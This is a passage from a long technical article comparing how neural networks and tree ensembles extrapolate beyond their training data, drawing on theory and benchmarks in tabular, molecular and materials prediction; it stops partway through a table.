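A neural network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough examples, if the support of the training distribution contains a connected region that every ray from the origin meets. In a special case, 2d examples are enough for a function of d inputs, with one example on each side of the origin along each of d orthogonal axes.

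The spring table fails this condition because all its weights are positive, so no ray towards negative inputs meets the data. Centring the data can fix this. If we subtract the average input, 5.5, from the inputs and the average target, 16.5, from the targets, the inputs run from −4.5 to 4.5 and the target is still three times the input. With enough examples across that range, the theorem applies and the wide network predicts 60 at a weight of 20, whether or not the real spring has a stop.

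Centring does not help with directions that the data never explored. Suppose the spring table also records temperature, always 20 degrees. A network could learn the function

3 × weight + 0.5 × temperature − 10,

which fits every example because the last two terms cancel at 20 degrees. At 600 degrees they add 290 millimetres to the prediction. A tree would ignore the temperature, but the network has a weight for it, and gradient descent changes that weight along with the bias, because the training data cannot separate their effects.

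Xu and colleagues tested how gaps in the training data affect extrapolation, using linear targets with up to 32 inputs. In some training sets they fixed one input at 0.1, and in others they allowed some inputs to take only positive or only negative values. The extrapolation errors were much larger than when the training data covered all directions. They point out that a linear model can recover a linear function as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others. A ReLU network needs more data because it can represent many more functions, which the data must rule out.

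### Other activations and built-in operations

The straight line comes from ReLU, and not every neural network produces one. For example, each unit in a tanh network levels off at 1 or −1, so the output becomes constant along any ray, much as a tree ensemble's does. Knowing only that a model is a neural network is therefore not enough to tell whether its predictions will grow or level off far from the data.

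In Xu and colleagues' tests, networks extrapolated well when their activation function resembled the target function. Tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but not other functions. With quadratic activations, a network with one hidden layer extrapolated a quadratic target well, but a network with three hidden layers did not. Each additional layer squares its inputs, so the deeper network computes a polynomial of degree up to 8. Cosine networks were hard to train with many inputs, so they were tested with only one or two.

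Rocha and colleagues found that the output of a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides of the training data. Each GELU unit is nearly linear far out on one side and nearly zero on the other, but a network generally contains units that face each way.

Engineers can also build the necessary nonlinear operation into the network and leave it only a linear step to learn. Xu and colleagues showed this with graph neural networks, which work on points joined by links and repeatedly update each point's values using those of its neighbours. One task was to find the length of the shortest path between two points. A standard algorithm computes it by repeating the step

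d(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + length of the link from v to u].

If the graph network takes the minimum itself, its trained part only has to learn the sum inside the brackets, which is linear. In a network that adds up the values of neighbouring points instead, the trained part has to imitate the minimum, a nonlinear function. The networks were trained on graphs with 20 to 40 points and link lengths from 1 to 5. On graphs with 50 to 70 points and lengths up to 10, those that took minimums were much more accurate than those that took sums. The difference would have been much smaller on graphs like those in training, where both kinds could do well.

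Transforming the inputs can have the same effect. In another task, the network predicted how stars move under gravity, and it extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. Xu and colleagues then gave it the gravitational term for each pair of stars, computed from the same masses and positions. This left the network only a linear step to learn, and extrapolation improved. The method requires knowing the right formula beforehand.

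Even when the architecture suited the task, how well networks extrapolated depended on their training data. One task was to find the largest number of links at any point in a graph. Networks with a built-in maximum operation extrapolated well after training on varied graphs, but less well after training on rings, ladders or graphs where every point had four links. The largest number of links hardly varies among those graphs.

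### How layer normalisation changes the result

Many modern networks include layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Values of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the input doubles and the values become 4, 8 and 12, the normalised values stay the same. Biases make this inexact near the origin, but their effect fades as the input moves far out in one direction, so the later layers receive nearly constant values.

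In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) use the neural tangent kernel to study infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks. They prove that without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. Normalising a single layer anywhere in the network keeps predictions within a finite bound for all inputs, whatever the training set.

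That limit applies to the average prediction over random starting weights, and it depends on the number of training examples, the size of their targets and the kernel. Unlike a forest's limit, it can lie far outside the range of the training targets. The proof also depends on how the network was trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that there may be no single limit that holds for all the weights that minimise the training loss, even with layer normalisation.

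In experiments with a sine, a straight line and a parabola as targets, ordinary ReLU networks with two hidden layers continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised networks soon levelled off. The normalised network therefore predicted the straight line less accurately. Whether levelling off helps depends on the task. On proteins larger than any in training, normalised networks reached an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary network and 0.27 for XGBoost.

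### Drift towards a constant on unfamiliar images

Image classifiers and language models have thousands of inputs, and those inputs rarely become unfamiliar by growing larger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on such inputs tend towards the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises the training loss if a model ignores its input:

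f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) · [ℓ(f, y₁) + … + ℓ(f, y_N)].

For squared error, this is the average target (16.5 in the spring table), which is also what boosting predicts before it adds any trees. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each class in the training data.

The experiments used eight training datasets, one of them with two different test sets:

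| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | The same kinds of image with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Artistic renditions; sketches |
| OfficeHome, product images | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | New subclasses of the same 17 classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | New subclasses of the same 26 classes |
| SkinLesionPixels | Images of patients from other countries |
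| UTKFace | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The score is the average probability that the classifier assigned to the correct source. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution. This happened with both convolutional networks and transformers, and with three different loss functions.

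Some of the networks predicted both an average and a spread, and their predicted spread grew on unfamiliar images. A move towards the best constant prediction would explain this, because a single spread that has to cover all the training targets must be wide. The simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs make all of a network's outputs smaller would not account for the wider spread.

The measurements have two weaknesses. A test set containing only one familiar type of image would score high because it is easy to distinguish from the full training set, even if the network handled it well. In the Amazon test, the only one that used text, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks are often less certain on inputs they misclassify, so this choice may have exaggerated the drift.

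### Why the features shrink

A layer multiplies its input features, φ(x), by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a decrease in the size of Wφ(x). After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions in feature space. Familiar inputs produce features along those directions, but unfamiliar inputs tend to produce features that point elsewhere, so the product is smaller.

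For example, if a unit has weights (1, 1), the features (5, 5) give a dot product of 10. The features (5, −5) are just as large but give zero, so the unit's output depends only on its bias. When this happens in several layers in a row, the input has little influence on the prediction, and the biases mostly determine it.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" examines networks given rotated handwritten digits and noisy CIFAR10 photographs. In the later layers, the product Wφ(x) of the layer's weights and its input features became smaller as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions to which W responds. With the features reaching a late layer all set to zero, each network's output was close to the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction that minimizes average training loss. The same trends appeared in a larger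 network trained on ImageNet.

Two other studies describe conditions that would produce this result. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) finds that bias terms drive networks towards the same constant early in training, before they have learned to use the input. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) considers classifiers trained with weight decay until the features of each class gather around a single point. It proves that these classifiers eventually map inputs from classes outside the training data to the origin, so the average output gives every class the same probability. If the training classes are equally common, that output is the optimal constant solution.

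The drift toward a constant prediction depends on how an input is unfamiliar, and it sometimes reverses. On adversarial digits, which are altered slightly to make a network fail, features were larger than on ordinary digits and predictions moved away from the constant, even though the simple classifier rated these digits as more unfamiliar.

The same happened with a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. Its predictions approached the constant when the images were blurred, but moved away from it when the images contained impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, in which case the noise strengthened a feature that the network already used.

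### When the constant is a cautious answer

Whether a drift towards the constant makes a system safer depends on what the constant leads the system to do. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a network could classify an image or abstain. A correct classification scored +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0.

In one experiment, a network learned to predict the reward for each option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. A correct label earned 1, a wrong label −4 and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the optimal constant solution is to abstain. As the images became less familiar, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, and the system abstained more often.

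The comparison system was a standard classifier that always chose the most probable class. Its constant solution is the mix of classes in the training data, which never leads it to abstain. The two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor earned more on shifted images, and the gap widened as the shift grew. These results held on four datasets. The reward predictor also came fairly close to a third system that used labelled examples of the shifted images to calibrate its confidence.

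The standard classifier was a weak baseline. With these rewards, choosing a class is better on average than abstaining only if the class is more than 80 percent likely to be correct, so an engineer could tell the standard classifier to abstain below 80 percent. The comparison left out the version of this rule that isn't calibrated on the shifted images. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not the best available, and that they meant the test to show how the choice of loss affects decisions on unfamiliar inputs.

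The constant can be a poor numerical prediction. At a weight of 20, 16.5 millimetres is further from the true stretch than the single tree's 30, whether or not the spring has a stop. A network that also predicts a spread would revert to a standard deviation of about 8.6 millimetres, that of the targets in the table. This is wide compared with the spreads it predicts for familiar inputs, but without a stop the true stretch would still be about five standard deviations from the prediction.

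### Reconciling the line with the constant

Moving along a ray multiplies every input by the same factor, which in an image is like making every pixel brighter. A sketch of a dog has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a dog, but they form a different pattern, so the sketch changes the input's direction and not its distance from the origin.

Kang and colleagues' theory shows why the distinction between an input's length and its direction matters. It covers ReLU networks without biases, except possibly in the last layer, and considers only inputs of length at most 1. Without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the value at every unit by 100, including the output. If the output isn't zero, it therefore grows linearly as the input is scaled up, as in Xu and colleagues' result. At a fixed length, the output can still be very small in an unfamiliar direction.

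Both results can therefore hold for the same network. Its predictions may change steeply along directions like those in its training data and hardly at all along others. If so, the network would predict nearly the constant for an unfamiliar image of ordinary brightness, but could make an extreme prediction for a familiar image with greatly inflated pixel values. Neither paper tested this combined explanation directly.

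Ziomek and colleagues propose that the number of input variables matters too. Their analysis suggests that with very many variables, the kernel of a ReLU network is almost constant until the input becomes quite large. The network would then give similar predictions across a region containing a great many unfamiliar inputs.

Layer normalisation stops a network's output from growing along a ray, but it does not seem to be necessary for the drift towards the optimal constant solution on images. Kang and colleagues trained networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither on digits and CIFAR10, and the features shrank in similar ways in all three. A network whose output levels off along a ray has not necessarily reached the optimal constant solution, because the limit that Ziomek and colleagues prove does not fix the value at which the output settles.

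Inputs from a table can be new in both ways. A price or weight higher than any in the training data moves an input outwards, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and an unseen combination of ordinary values changes its direction. Kang and colleagues tested images and text but no tables, so their results are weak evidence about a network that predicts from a dozen columns.

The predictions of tabular foundation models also depend on the rows they receive as context. Nguyen and colleagues prove a theorem about these models that assumes the features of very unfamiliar rows are nearly orthogonal to those of familiar rows, an idea close to Kang and colleagues' mechanism. They estimated the theorem's condition on ten benchmarks, and it held on none of them. On nine of the ten, however, training the model to change its predictions on new rows interfered less with its accuracy on familiar rows if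 the new rows were shifted, a weaker effect that the proof relies on.

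## Which is more accurate in controlled tests of extrapolation?

Neural networks extrapolate more accurately than tree ensembles in some controlled tests and no better in others. In all of them, researchers keep the rule that produces the targets the same and choose queries outside the training data. The ranking depends heavily on what they hold out, which may be the examples with the largest targets, a region of the input space, or a whole class of objects, such as every material that contains oxygen.

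### Exact computations with the largest answers held out

Holding out the largest targets should favour networks, since a forest cannot predict above its training maximum. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TabularMath* on 114 exact computations. They had the language model GPT-5 turn 100 school word problems and 14 mathematics competition problems into short programs with variable inputs, then ran each program on many inputs to produce a table of 2,048 rows. One of their examples computes an item's cost from its base price p, discount d and tax rate t as p(1 − d)(1 + t), so an item priced at $125 with a 20 percent discount and 8 percent tax costs $108.

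The main comparison used 128 rows sampled from each table and sorted by target. The models trained on the 102 rows with the lowest targets and predicted the targets of the other 26 (the queries). In the school problems, 96.2 percent of the queries had a target above every training target. The inputs shifted much less, and 82.3 percent of the queries had every original input inside its training range.

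Under the pricing rule, a target can fall outside the training range even when each of its inputs is within it. Suppose tax is always 10 percent, and the training data includes a $200 item with a 15 percent discount, which costs $187, and a $150 item with no discount, which costs $165. A $200 item with no discount combines familiar values in a new way and costs $220, more than either.

Cheng and colleagues scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average target of the queries. That average is not available in advance, so a model can score below 0 without making wildly wrong predictions. For example, if the queries' targets are spread evenly over an interval of width w, always predicting the lower end gives a mean squared error of w²/3. The variance of the targets is w²/12, so R² is 1 − 4 = −3.

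The table gives medians over the 100 school problems at 128 rows. The last column is the average share of predictions that round to the correct whole number. TabM is an ensemble of networks that share parameters, and RealMLP is an ordinary feedforward network with carefully chosen default settings.

| Model | R², random queries | R², largest targets | Exact answers, largest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
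| TabPFN v2.5 | 0.999 | 0.76 | 7.8% |
| TabM | 0.957 | −1.18 | 0.3% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.989 | −1.34 | 3.8% |
| Always the training maximum | – | −1.67 | 3.9% |
| LightGBM | 0.813 | −3.35 | 0.2% |
| XGBoost | 0.823 | −4.06 | 0.0% |
| Random forest | 0.795 | −4.30 | 0.0% |
| RealMLP | 0.768 | −4.35 | 0.3% |
| CatBoost | 0.813 | −5.22 | 0.0% |

Only TabPFN v2.5, a tabular foundation model, had a positive median on the largest targets. TabM and both versions of TabPFN did better than always predicting the training maximum, while RealMLP and all the tree ensembles did worse.

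### Why the trees fell short of their own ceiling

Every query in this split has a target at or above the largest training target. A model that cannot predict above that value therefore does best by predicting it every time, so −1.67 is the highest median a random forest could have reached. The forest scored much lower because most queries had ordinary inputs and landed in leaves with ordinary training rows. The $200 item with no discount may share a leaf with other $200 items, but all of those in the training data had discounts large enough to keep the cost down.

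The boosted models can exceed the training maximum for unseen combinations of inputs, although Cheng and colleagues state that they cannot. If the pricing example also included a $150 item with a 15 percent discount, costing $140.25, boosted one-split trees that fit all three items perfectly would predict 187 + 165 − 140.25 = $211.75 for the new combination. That is well above the largest training target and fairly close to the true $220. Any such overshoots did not help much in the benchmark, since all three boosted models scored below the training maximum.

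### Why ordinary networks did not reliably beat trees

A ReLU network can continue a straight line beyond its training range, but this was of limited use because four fifths of the queries had every input in range. Accuracy depended mainly on learning the right rule for combining the inputs. The tables averaged about 45 columns, including derived ones such as logarithms and remainders, so a flexible network could fit 102 rows with many different rules. RealMLP had not learned the computations well even for random queries, where its R² was lower than XGBoost's.

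A poor fit is only part of the explanation. With 2,048 rows, RealMLP and XGBoost both scored 0.993 on random queries, but −1.50 and −1.48 on the largest targets. TabM, with only 512 rows, scored 0.994 on random queries and 0.03 on the largest targets. RealMLP and TabM are both neural networks and fit the random queries about equally well, yet on the largest targets RealMLP scored much closer to XGBoost, a boosted tree model, than to TabM. Cheng and colleagues ran each model in a single fixed configuration, so their results do not show which design choices caused the difference.

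### What more rows changed

In the larger samples, the models again trained on the lowest four fifths of the targets and predicted the highest fifth.

| Model | R² at 128 rows | 512 rows | 2,048 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| TabM | −1.18 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| RealMLP | −4.35 | −2.00 | −1.50 |
| XGBoost | −4.06 | −2.50 | −1.48 |
| Random forest | −4.30 | −3.35 | −2.66 |

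More rows helped most models. The forest probably improved because more data let its trees separate the highest training targets more finely, which moves predictions for large queries closer to the training maximum but not past it. TabM's improvement did not have this limit, and with 2,048 rows TabM had the highest median of any model in the benchmark's tabular group.

With more rows, TabPFN v2.5 improved on random targets but got worse on the largest ones. Its share of exact answers to random queries rose from 39.5 percent at 128 rows to 62.0 percent at 2,048, while its R² on the largest targets fell by nearly 0.5. An engineer who tested the model only on randomly held-out rows would have seen the improvement but missed the decline.

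### Following the trend without finding the answer

A high R² does not mean that any answer is correct. If every prediction is exactly one unit too high, then

R² = 1 − 1/σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the queries' targets. With a standard deviation of 10, the score is 0.99 and not a single whole-number answer is right.

TabPFN v2.5 often came close to the right answer without matching it exactly. Its R² on the largest targets was above 0.8 for 42 of the 100 school problems, but in 33 of those 42, fewer than 20 percent of its predictions were exactly right. It made no exact predictions in 70 of the 100 problems. Predictions like these may be good enough for planning next year's stock, but not for calculating a customer's bill.

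The training rows contained enough information to do much better. PySR, a symbolic regression program, searched for a formula that fit the data, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, rounding down and absolute values. It had two minutes per table and used only the original inputs. PySR answered 76.1 percent of the queries exactly and solved 72 of the 100 problems completely, while TabPFN v2.5 solved two. PySR's accuracy was 76.5 percent when all the inputs were in range and 69.8 percent when at least one was not.

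Simple formulas also did well when their form matched the computation:

| Method | 14 linear problems | 11 multiplicative problems | 19 quadratic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear regression on logarithms | 28.3% | 100% | 2.0% |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 33.5% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| XGBoost | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The perfect scores partly follow from how Cheng and colleagues sorted the problems. They labelled a problem linear, for instance, if a linear formula reproduced almost all of its full table. But they fitted the regressions to only the 102 rows with the lowest targets, and the regressions still recovered the rule that held for the highest. The linear assumption was useless on the multiplicative problems.

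These tests suit PySR because school word problems are mostly short chains of arithmetic, and the targets contained no noise. On 13 of the competition problems, PySR answered only 15.7 percent of the queries exactly, and TabPFN v2.5 answered none. Always predicting the training maximum scored 10.4 percent, because some queries had the same target as the highest training row. A strong inductive bias towards formulas helps far more when the search can express the right formula.

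The language model GPT-OSS-120B, which received the rows as text, also tended to get either every query right or none. Of the 87 school problems with a score, it answered every query correctly in 32 and none in 49. Its errors in those 49 were large, with a median R² of −11.1.

### Regions cut out of the interior

When the held-out examples lie in the middle of the data, a ceiling on predicted target values matters less than how the model fills the gap. A tree's predictions jump partway across, whereas a smooth curve can join the two sides.

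Dimitriadis and colleagues compared LightGBM with their additive model, which bridges gaps smoothly. It sums functions of single features and of pairs of features. Each function is built from splines, which are curves made of short segments joined at fixed points. The model learns by gradient descent, as a neural network does, but its additive form limits how the features can interact.

They built the test sets with an adversarial procedure:

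1. An evolutionary search proposes a compact region inside the data, and its examples become the test set.
2. A simple model trains on the remaining examples and predicts the ones in the region.
3. The search adjusts the region to make those predictions worse, and the simple model trains again.
4. After several runs, the researchers keep the hardest regions for each dataset.

The simple model was nearest-neighbour regression for 28 of the 40 datasets and support vector regression for the other 12. Dimitriadis and colleagues preferred the nearest-neighbour model because they expected it to bias the comparison least. That choice may still have disadvantaged LightGBM, since trees also predict from groups of nearby examples.

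The additive model's R² fell by an average of 0.247 less than LightGBM's between an ordinary test set and the cut-out regions (one-sided p = 0.006 in a bootstrap test and 0.023 in a t-test). On a dataset about treasury securities, the additive model's R² fell from 0.995 to 0.904, while LightGBM's fell from 0.992 to −0.275. But on a dataset about correcting bias in forecasts, the additive model's R² fell from 0.924 to 0.111, while LightGBM's fell only from 0.933 to 0.748.

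The statistical tests covered only 22 of the 40 datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues excluded datasets where both models failed in the cut-out regions, where both remained very accurate, or where neither had learned the ordinary data well. These exclusions removed the additive model's worst failures, although the rules sound neutral. On two datasets about computer activity, its R² in the cut-out regions was about −111 and −232, compared with −5.7 and −5.5 for LightGBM. Including either dataset would have reversed the average difference.

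The additive model's R² held up better than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets in the comparison, but on only 6 of the 18 datasets excluded from it. Its advantage was therefore common but unreliable, and its largest errors, on two datasets, were far worse than LightGBM's. Those two datasets matter more than the average to someone who needs a limit on the error.

The study also has a narrow scope. Dimitriadis and colleagues designed the winning model themselves, compared it with only one tree method and used only numerical features. They did not test an ordinary neural network on these regions, so the result supports using smooth additive structure in many interior gaps but provides little evidence about neural networks in general.

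### Materials with new elements or structures

Materials scientists often want predictions for substances unlike any in their databases. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) describes two ways to split data to test such predictions. In the first, the test materials belong to structural groups absent from the training data, but their property values stay within the training range. In the second, the structural groups are familiar, but the formation energies lie outside the training range. Formation energy measures how stable a compound is relative to its elements.

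Tree ensembles can do well when only the kind of material is new, because the correct prediction may lie well within the range of values they can predict. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 such tests on three databases. In each test, they trained the models on all materials except one group, such as those containing magnesium, and tested them on that group.

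The random forest and XGBoost took as input 273 numerical descriptors of each material's composition and structure, while ALIGNN, a graph neural network, took the crystal as a network of atoms and bonds. On a random test set of formation energies from the Materials Project database, ALIGNN had an R² of 0.996, compared with 0.979 for XGBoost and 0.970 for the random forest.

When one element was left out at a time, ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 in 85 percent of the tests and XGBoost's in 68 percent. But for materials containing hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, the hardest elements, the random forest was the best or second-best model, although it had the lowest accuracy on the random test set. When Li and colleagues removed a whole row of the periodic table, the tree ensembles matched or beat the deep learning models in most tests.

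ALIGNN kept its lead when the crystal structures were new. Its R² was above 0.95 every time the researchers left a space group (a class of crystal symmetry) out of the training data. When they left out materials resembling a known structural prototype, XGBoost's average errors were two to three times as large as ALIGNN's.

The results of these comparisons depend on the inputs as well as the models. The descriptors included properties such as electronegativity, so a tree could treat an unseen element like a similar one in its training data. A language model that received each crystal as a text description did worst in most tests where an element was left out of the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that the text did not encode the similarities between elements that the other models could use.

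Many of these tests also required less extrapolation than they appeared to, because compounds of an element missing from the training data can still resemble the training examples. Li and colleagues mapped the materials by the features each model used and checked whether the test materials fell in regions with many training examples. For ALIGNN, 76 percent of the magnesium compounds in one database fell inside such regions. For oxygen, 87 percent of the compounds fell outside them, and the R² for those outside was close to zero.

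More training sometimes made both kinds of model less accurate on the truly unfamiliar materials. In the largest database, ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds increased fivefold as the training set grew from about 10,000 to a million materials, none of which contained hydrogen. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell during its first 20 rounds of boosting and then rose steadily, while its error on ordinary test materials kept falling. The pattern resembles the decline of TabPFN v2.5 on the largest targets in TabularMath.

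*A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* (2022) also found an advantage for trees. XGBoost was more accurate on new materials than the neural network ALIGNN by all three measures used, and the traditional models lost less of their accuracy than the network did.

### Molecules with extreme properties

Chemists looking for a molecule with a record-breaking property need models that can predict values beyond the range in the training data. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on ten molecular properties, including density, heat capacity and several electronic energies. For each property, it estimated how common each value was and held out the molecules with the rarest values, which usually lay at both ends of the range. For the eight properties from the larger of the two datasets, it held out the rarest 10 percent.

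One model was a random forest and the other 14 were neural networks, including a plain feedforward network that used the same molecular descriptors as the forest. No model did well on all ten properties. Even the best model's average error was about three times as large on the extreme molecules as on ordinary ones.

For most of the models that failed, a plot of predictions against true values had an S shape that flattened at both ends, which resembles how trees fail. The models often identified extreme molecules as extreme, but their predictions did not extend far enough beyond the training range. Networks can therefore stay close to the range of their training targets in practice, even when their architecture doesn't require it.

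Graph networks that used the distances between atoms in three dimensions did best. One of them, GotenNet, had the lowest error on extreme molecules for seven of the ten properties. But no model did well on the electronic energies or the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is distributed in a molecule. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that the inputs lacked the necessary information about electronic structure.

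Pretraining on large collections of molecules reduced the average error of three chemical language models by 12 to 35 percent on ordinary molecules, but did not significantly improve their predictions for extreme ones.

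## Which is more accurate when real data change over time or between places?

Neither family is consistently more accurate when real data change. Boosted trees and well-tuned neural networks usually have similar accuracy on data from later dates or new places, and a model's accuracy on ordinary test data predicts its accuracy after the shift better than its family does. In a bank or a hospital, the inputs, the mix of outcomes and the relationship between inputs and outcomes can all change at once, whereas researchers kept that relationship fixed in the controlled tests.

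### Splitting by time and by group

A temporal split puts data up to some date in the training set and later data in the test set, as Bob's fraud detector required. A grouped split puts all the rows from each hospital, customer or region in either the training set or the test set.

A random split puts rows from the same group in both the training and test sets. Suppose a table holds several voice recordings from each of 30 people, and the target is whether the speaker has Parkinson's disease. After a random split, nearly every speaker in the test set also appears in the training set. A model can then score well by recognising a voice and predicting the diagnosis that person has in the training set, which doesn't work for a new patient.

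*Beyond IID* measured this effect on two grouped datasets. Under a random split, almost every model's error fell to zero on a chemistry dataset called musk, and the other task, predicting how long algorithms take to run, became much easier. Judging by the reported rank correlations, roughly a fifth of the pairs of methods also swapped places in the rankings on musk, and roughly a quarter did on the other dataset.

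A better test is to train models on earlier data and evaluate them on later data, but older benchmarks rarely allowed this. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets from earlier comparisons of tabular models. The data might have drifted over time in 53 of them, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for such a split.

### Rankings on random, temporal and grouped tasks

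*Beyond IID* introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 103 tasks with random splits, 21 with temporal splits and 18 with grouped splits. Three of its 11 models are tabular foundation models, which ran with their default settings. The other eight each ran in three ways, with default settings, after a search over 25 configurations, and as an ensemble of the tuned configurations.

The benchmark summarises the results as Elo ratings, which depend on how often each method beats the others. A default XGBoost model has a rating of 1,000. ExtraTrees is a relative of the random forest that chooses its split thresholds at random.

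| Model | Elo, default | Elo, tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (network) | 1,056 | 1,283 |
| TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model) | 1,224 | – |
| TabM (network) | 1,111 | 1,212 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,139 | 1,208 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 1,205 | – |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 991 | 1,188 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,000 | 1,138 |
| TabDPT (foundation model) | 1,052 | – |
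| ExtraTrees | 863 | 1,008 |
| Random forest | 875 | 962 |
| Linear model | 792 | 889 |

On the usual Elo scale, RealMLP's 75-point lead over CatBoost means it would win about 61 percent of their comparisons. That lead depends on tuning and ensembling, because RealMLP trails CatBoost by 83 points when both use default settings. Differences within a family are also large, with CatBoost 246 points ahead of the random forest, another tree ensemble.

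These ratings cover all 142 datasets, most of which have random splits. The order at the top changes with the type of task:

| Task type | Datasets | Best average rank | Pairs of methods with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 103 | TabICLv2 | 75.5% |
| Temporal | 21 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 43.9% |
| Grouped | 18 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 5.1% |

On the grouped tasks, only 18 of 351 pairs of methods differed significantly, so the order below first place is mostly uncertain.

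Dataset size explains the foundation models' weaker results on the table's temporal datasets better than the passage of time does. Of the temporal datasets, 57 percent had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 percent of the others. *Beyond IID* fitted a regression to the best foundation model's rank among 28 entries on each dataset. Taken alone, a temporal split was associated with a rank 3.8 places worse. After accounting for size and other properties, the difference was 0.2 places, well within the margin of error. In the same regression, having more than 100,000 rows was still associated with a rank 8.0 places worse, and a grouped split with a rank 5.9 places worse.

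Some of the deficit on grouped tasks may come from how the benchmark prepared the data. It removed the column identifying the group or replaced it with summary statistics about the group's rows. This preparation helped on average, but TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better without it.

Four of the authors work at Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, and another helped create both TabICLv2 and RealMLP, the models with the best average ranks in the table above. The finding that TabPFN trails on large and grouped data is more credible because it runs against Prior Labs' commercial interest, but RealMLP's first places don't have that added credibility.

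Even when the data don't shift, it is hard to say which family is more accurate. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN across 3,030 datasets, without testing for shift, and found no dominant family.

### How much ordinary accuracy predicts

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Each task tested models on a part of the population held out from training. For example, models trained on patients admitted to hospital through some routes had to predict readmission for patients admitted through others. The methods included XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, an ordinary neural network, five specialised tabular networks and several techniques designed to resist such shifts.

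The shift gap, the drop in accuracy from ordinary to shifted test data, varied widely between tasks. For the best tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model, it was 34.5 percentage points for predicting students' answers at new schools and 1.3 points for predicting incomes in new regions.

Across all tasks and methods, ordinary and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, so ordinary accuracy accounts for about 66 percent (0.81 squared) of the variance in shifted accuracy. When Gardner and colleagues added the change in the mix of outcomes to a linear regression, the two together accounted for about 99 percent.

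Accuracy depends on how common each outcome is. Suppose 80 percent of borrowers in the training region repay their loans, but only 60 percent do in a new region. A model that predicts repayment for everybody drops from 80 to 60 percent accuracy, whether it is a tree ensemble or a neural network.

The choice of model family can still matter even though the regression explains 99 percent of the variance in shifted accuracy, because much of that variance comes from differences between tasks. If shifted accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points across all the results, the unexplained 1 percent of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1 point. A difference of that size can separate two good models on the same task. The regression also can't be used to predict accuracy in a new population, because it depends on how the mix of outcomes changes, which nobody knows before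 collecting labels there.

The direct comparison also found that model family made little difference. No method consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on shifted data. Gardner and colleagues had chosen only tasks on which strong tuned baselines lost a significant amount of accuracy under shift. If anything, that choice should have counted against boosted trees, so the result is more convincing than if they had chosen tasks because trees did well on them.

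A model with a smaller shift gap (the drop in accuracy from ordinary to shifted data) isn't necessarily the better choice. For example, a model that falls from 82 to 79 percent has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90 to 80 percent, but it's less accurate on both kinds of data. Techniques designed to resist shifts tended to narrow the gap by lowering accuracy on ordinary data, not by raising it on shifted data.

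### Foundation models on three of the same tasks

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, each with its default settings, on three TableShift tasks.

| Task | Held-out population | Training rows | Ordinary test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying a home equity loan (HELOC) | A different estimated level of credit risk | 2,220 | 278 |
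| High lead levels in children's blood | Households at a different poverty level | 11,807 | 1,476 |
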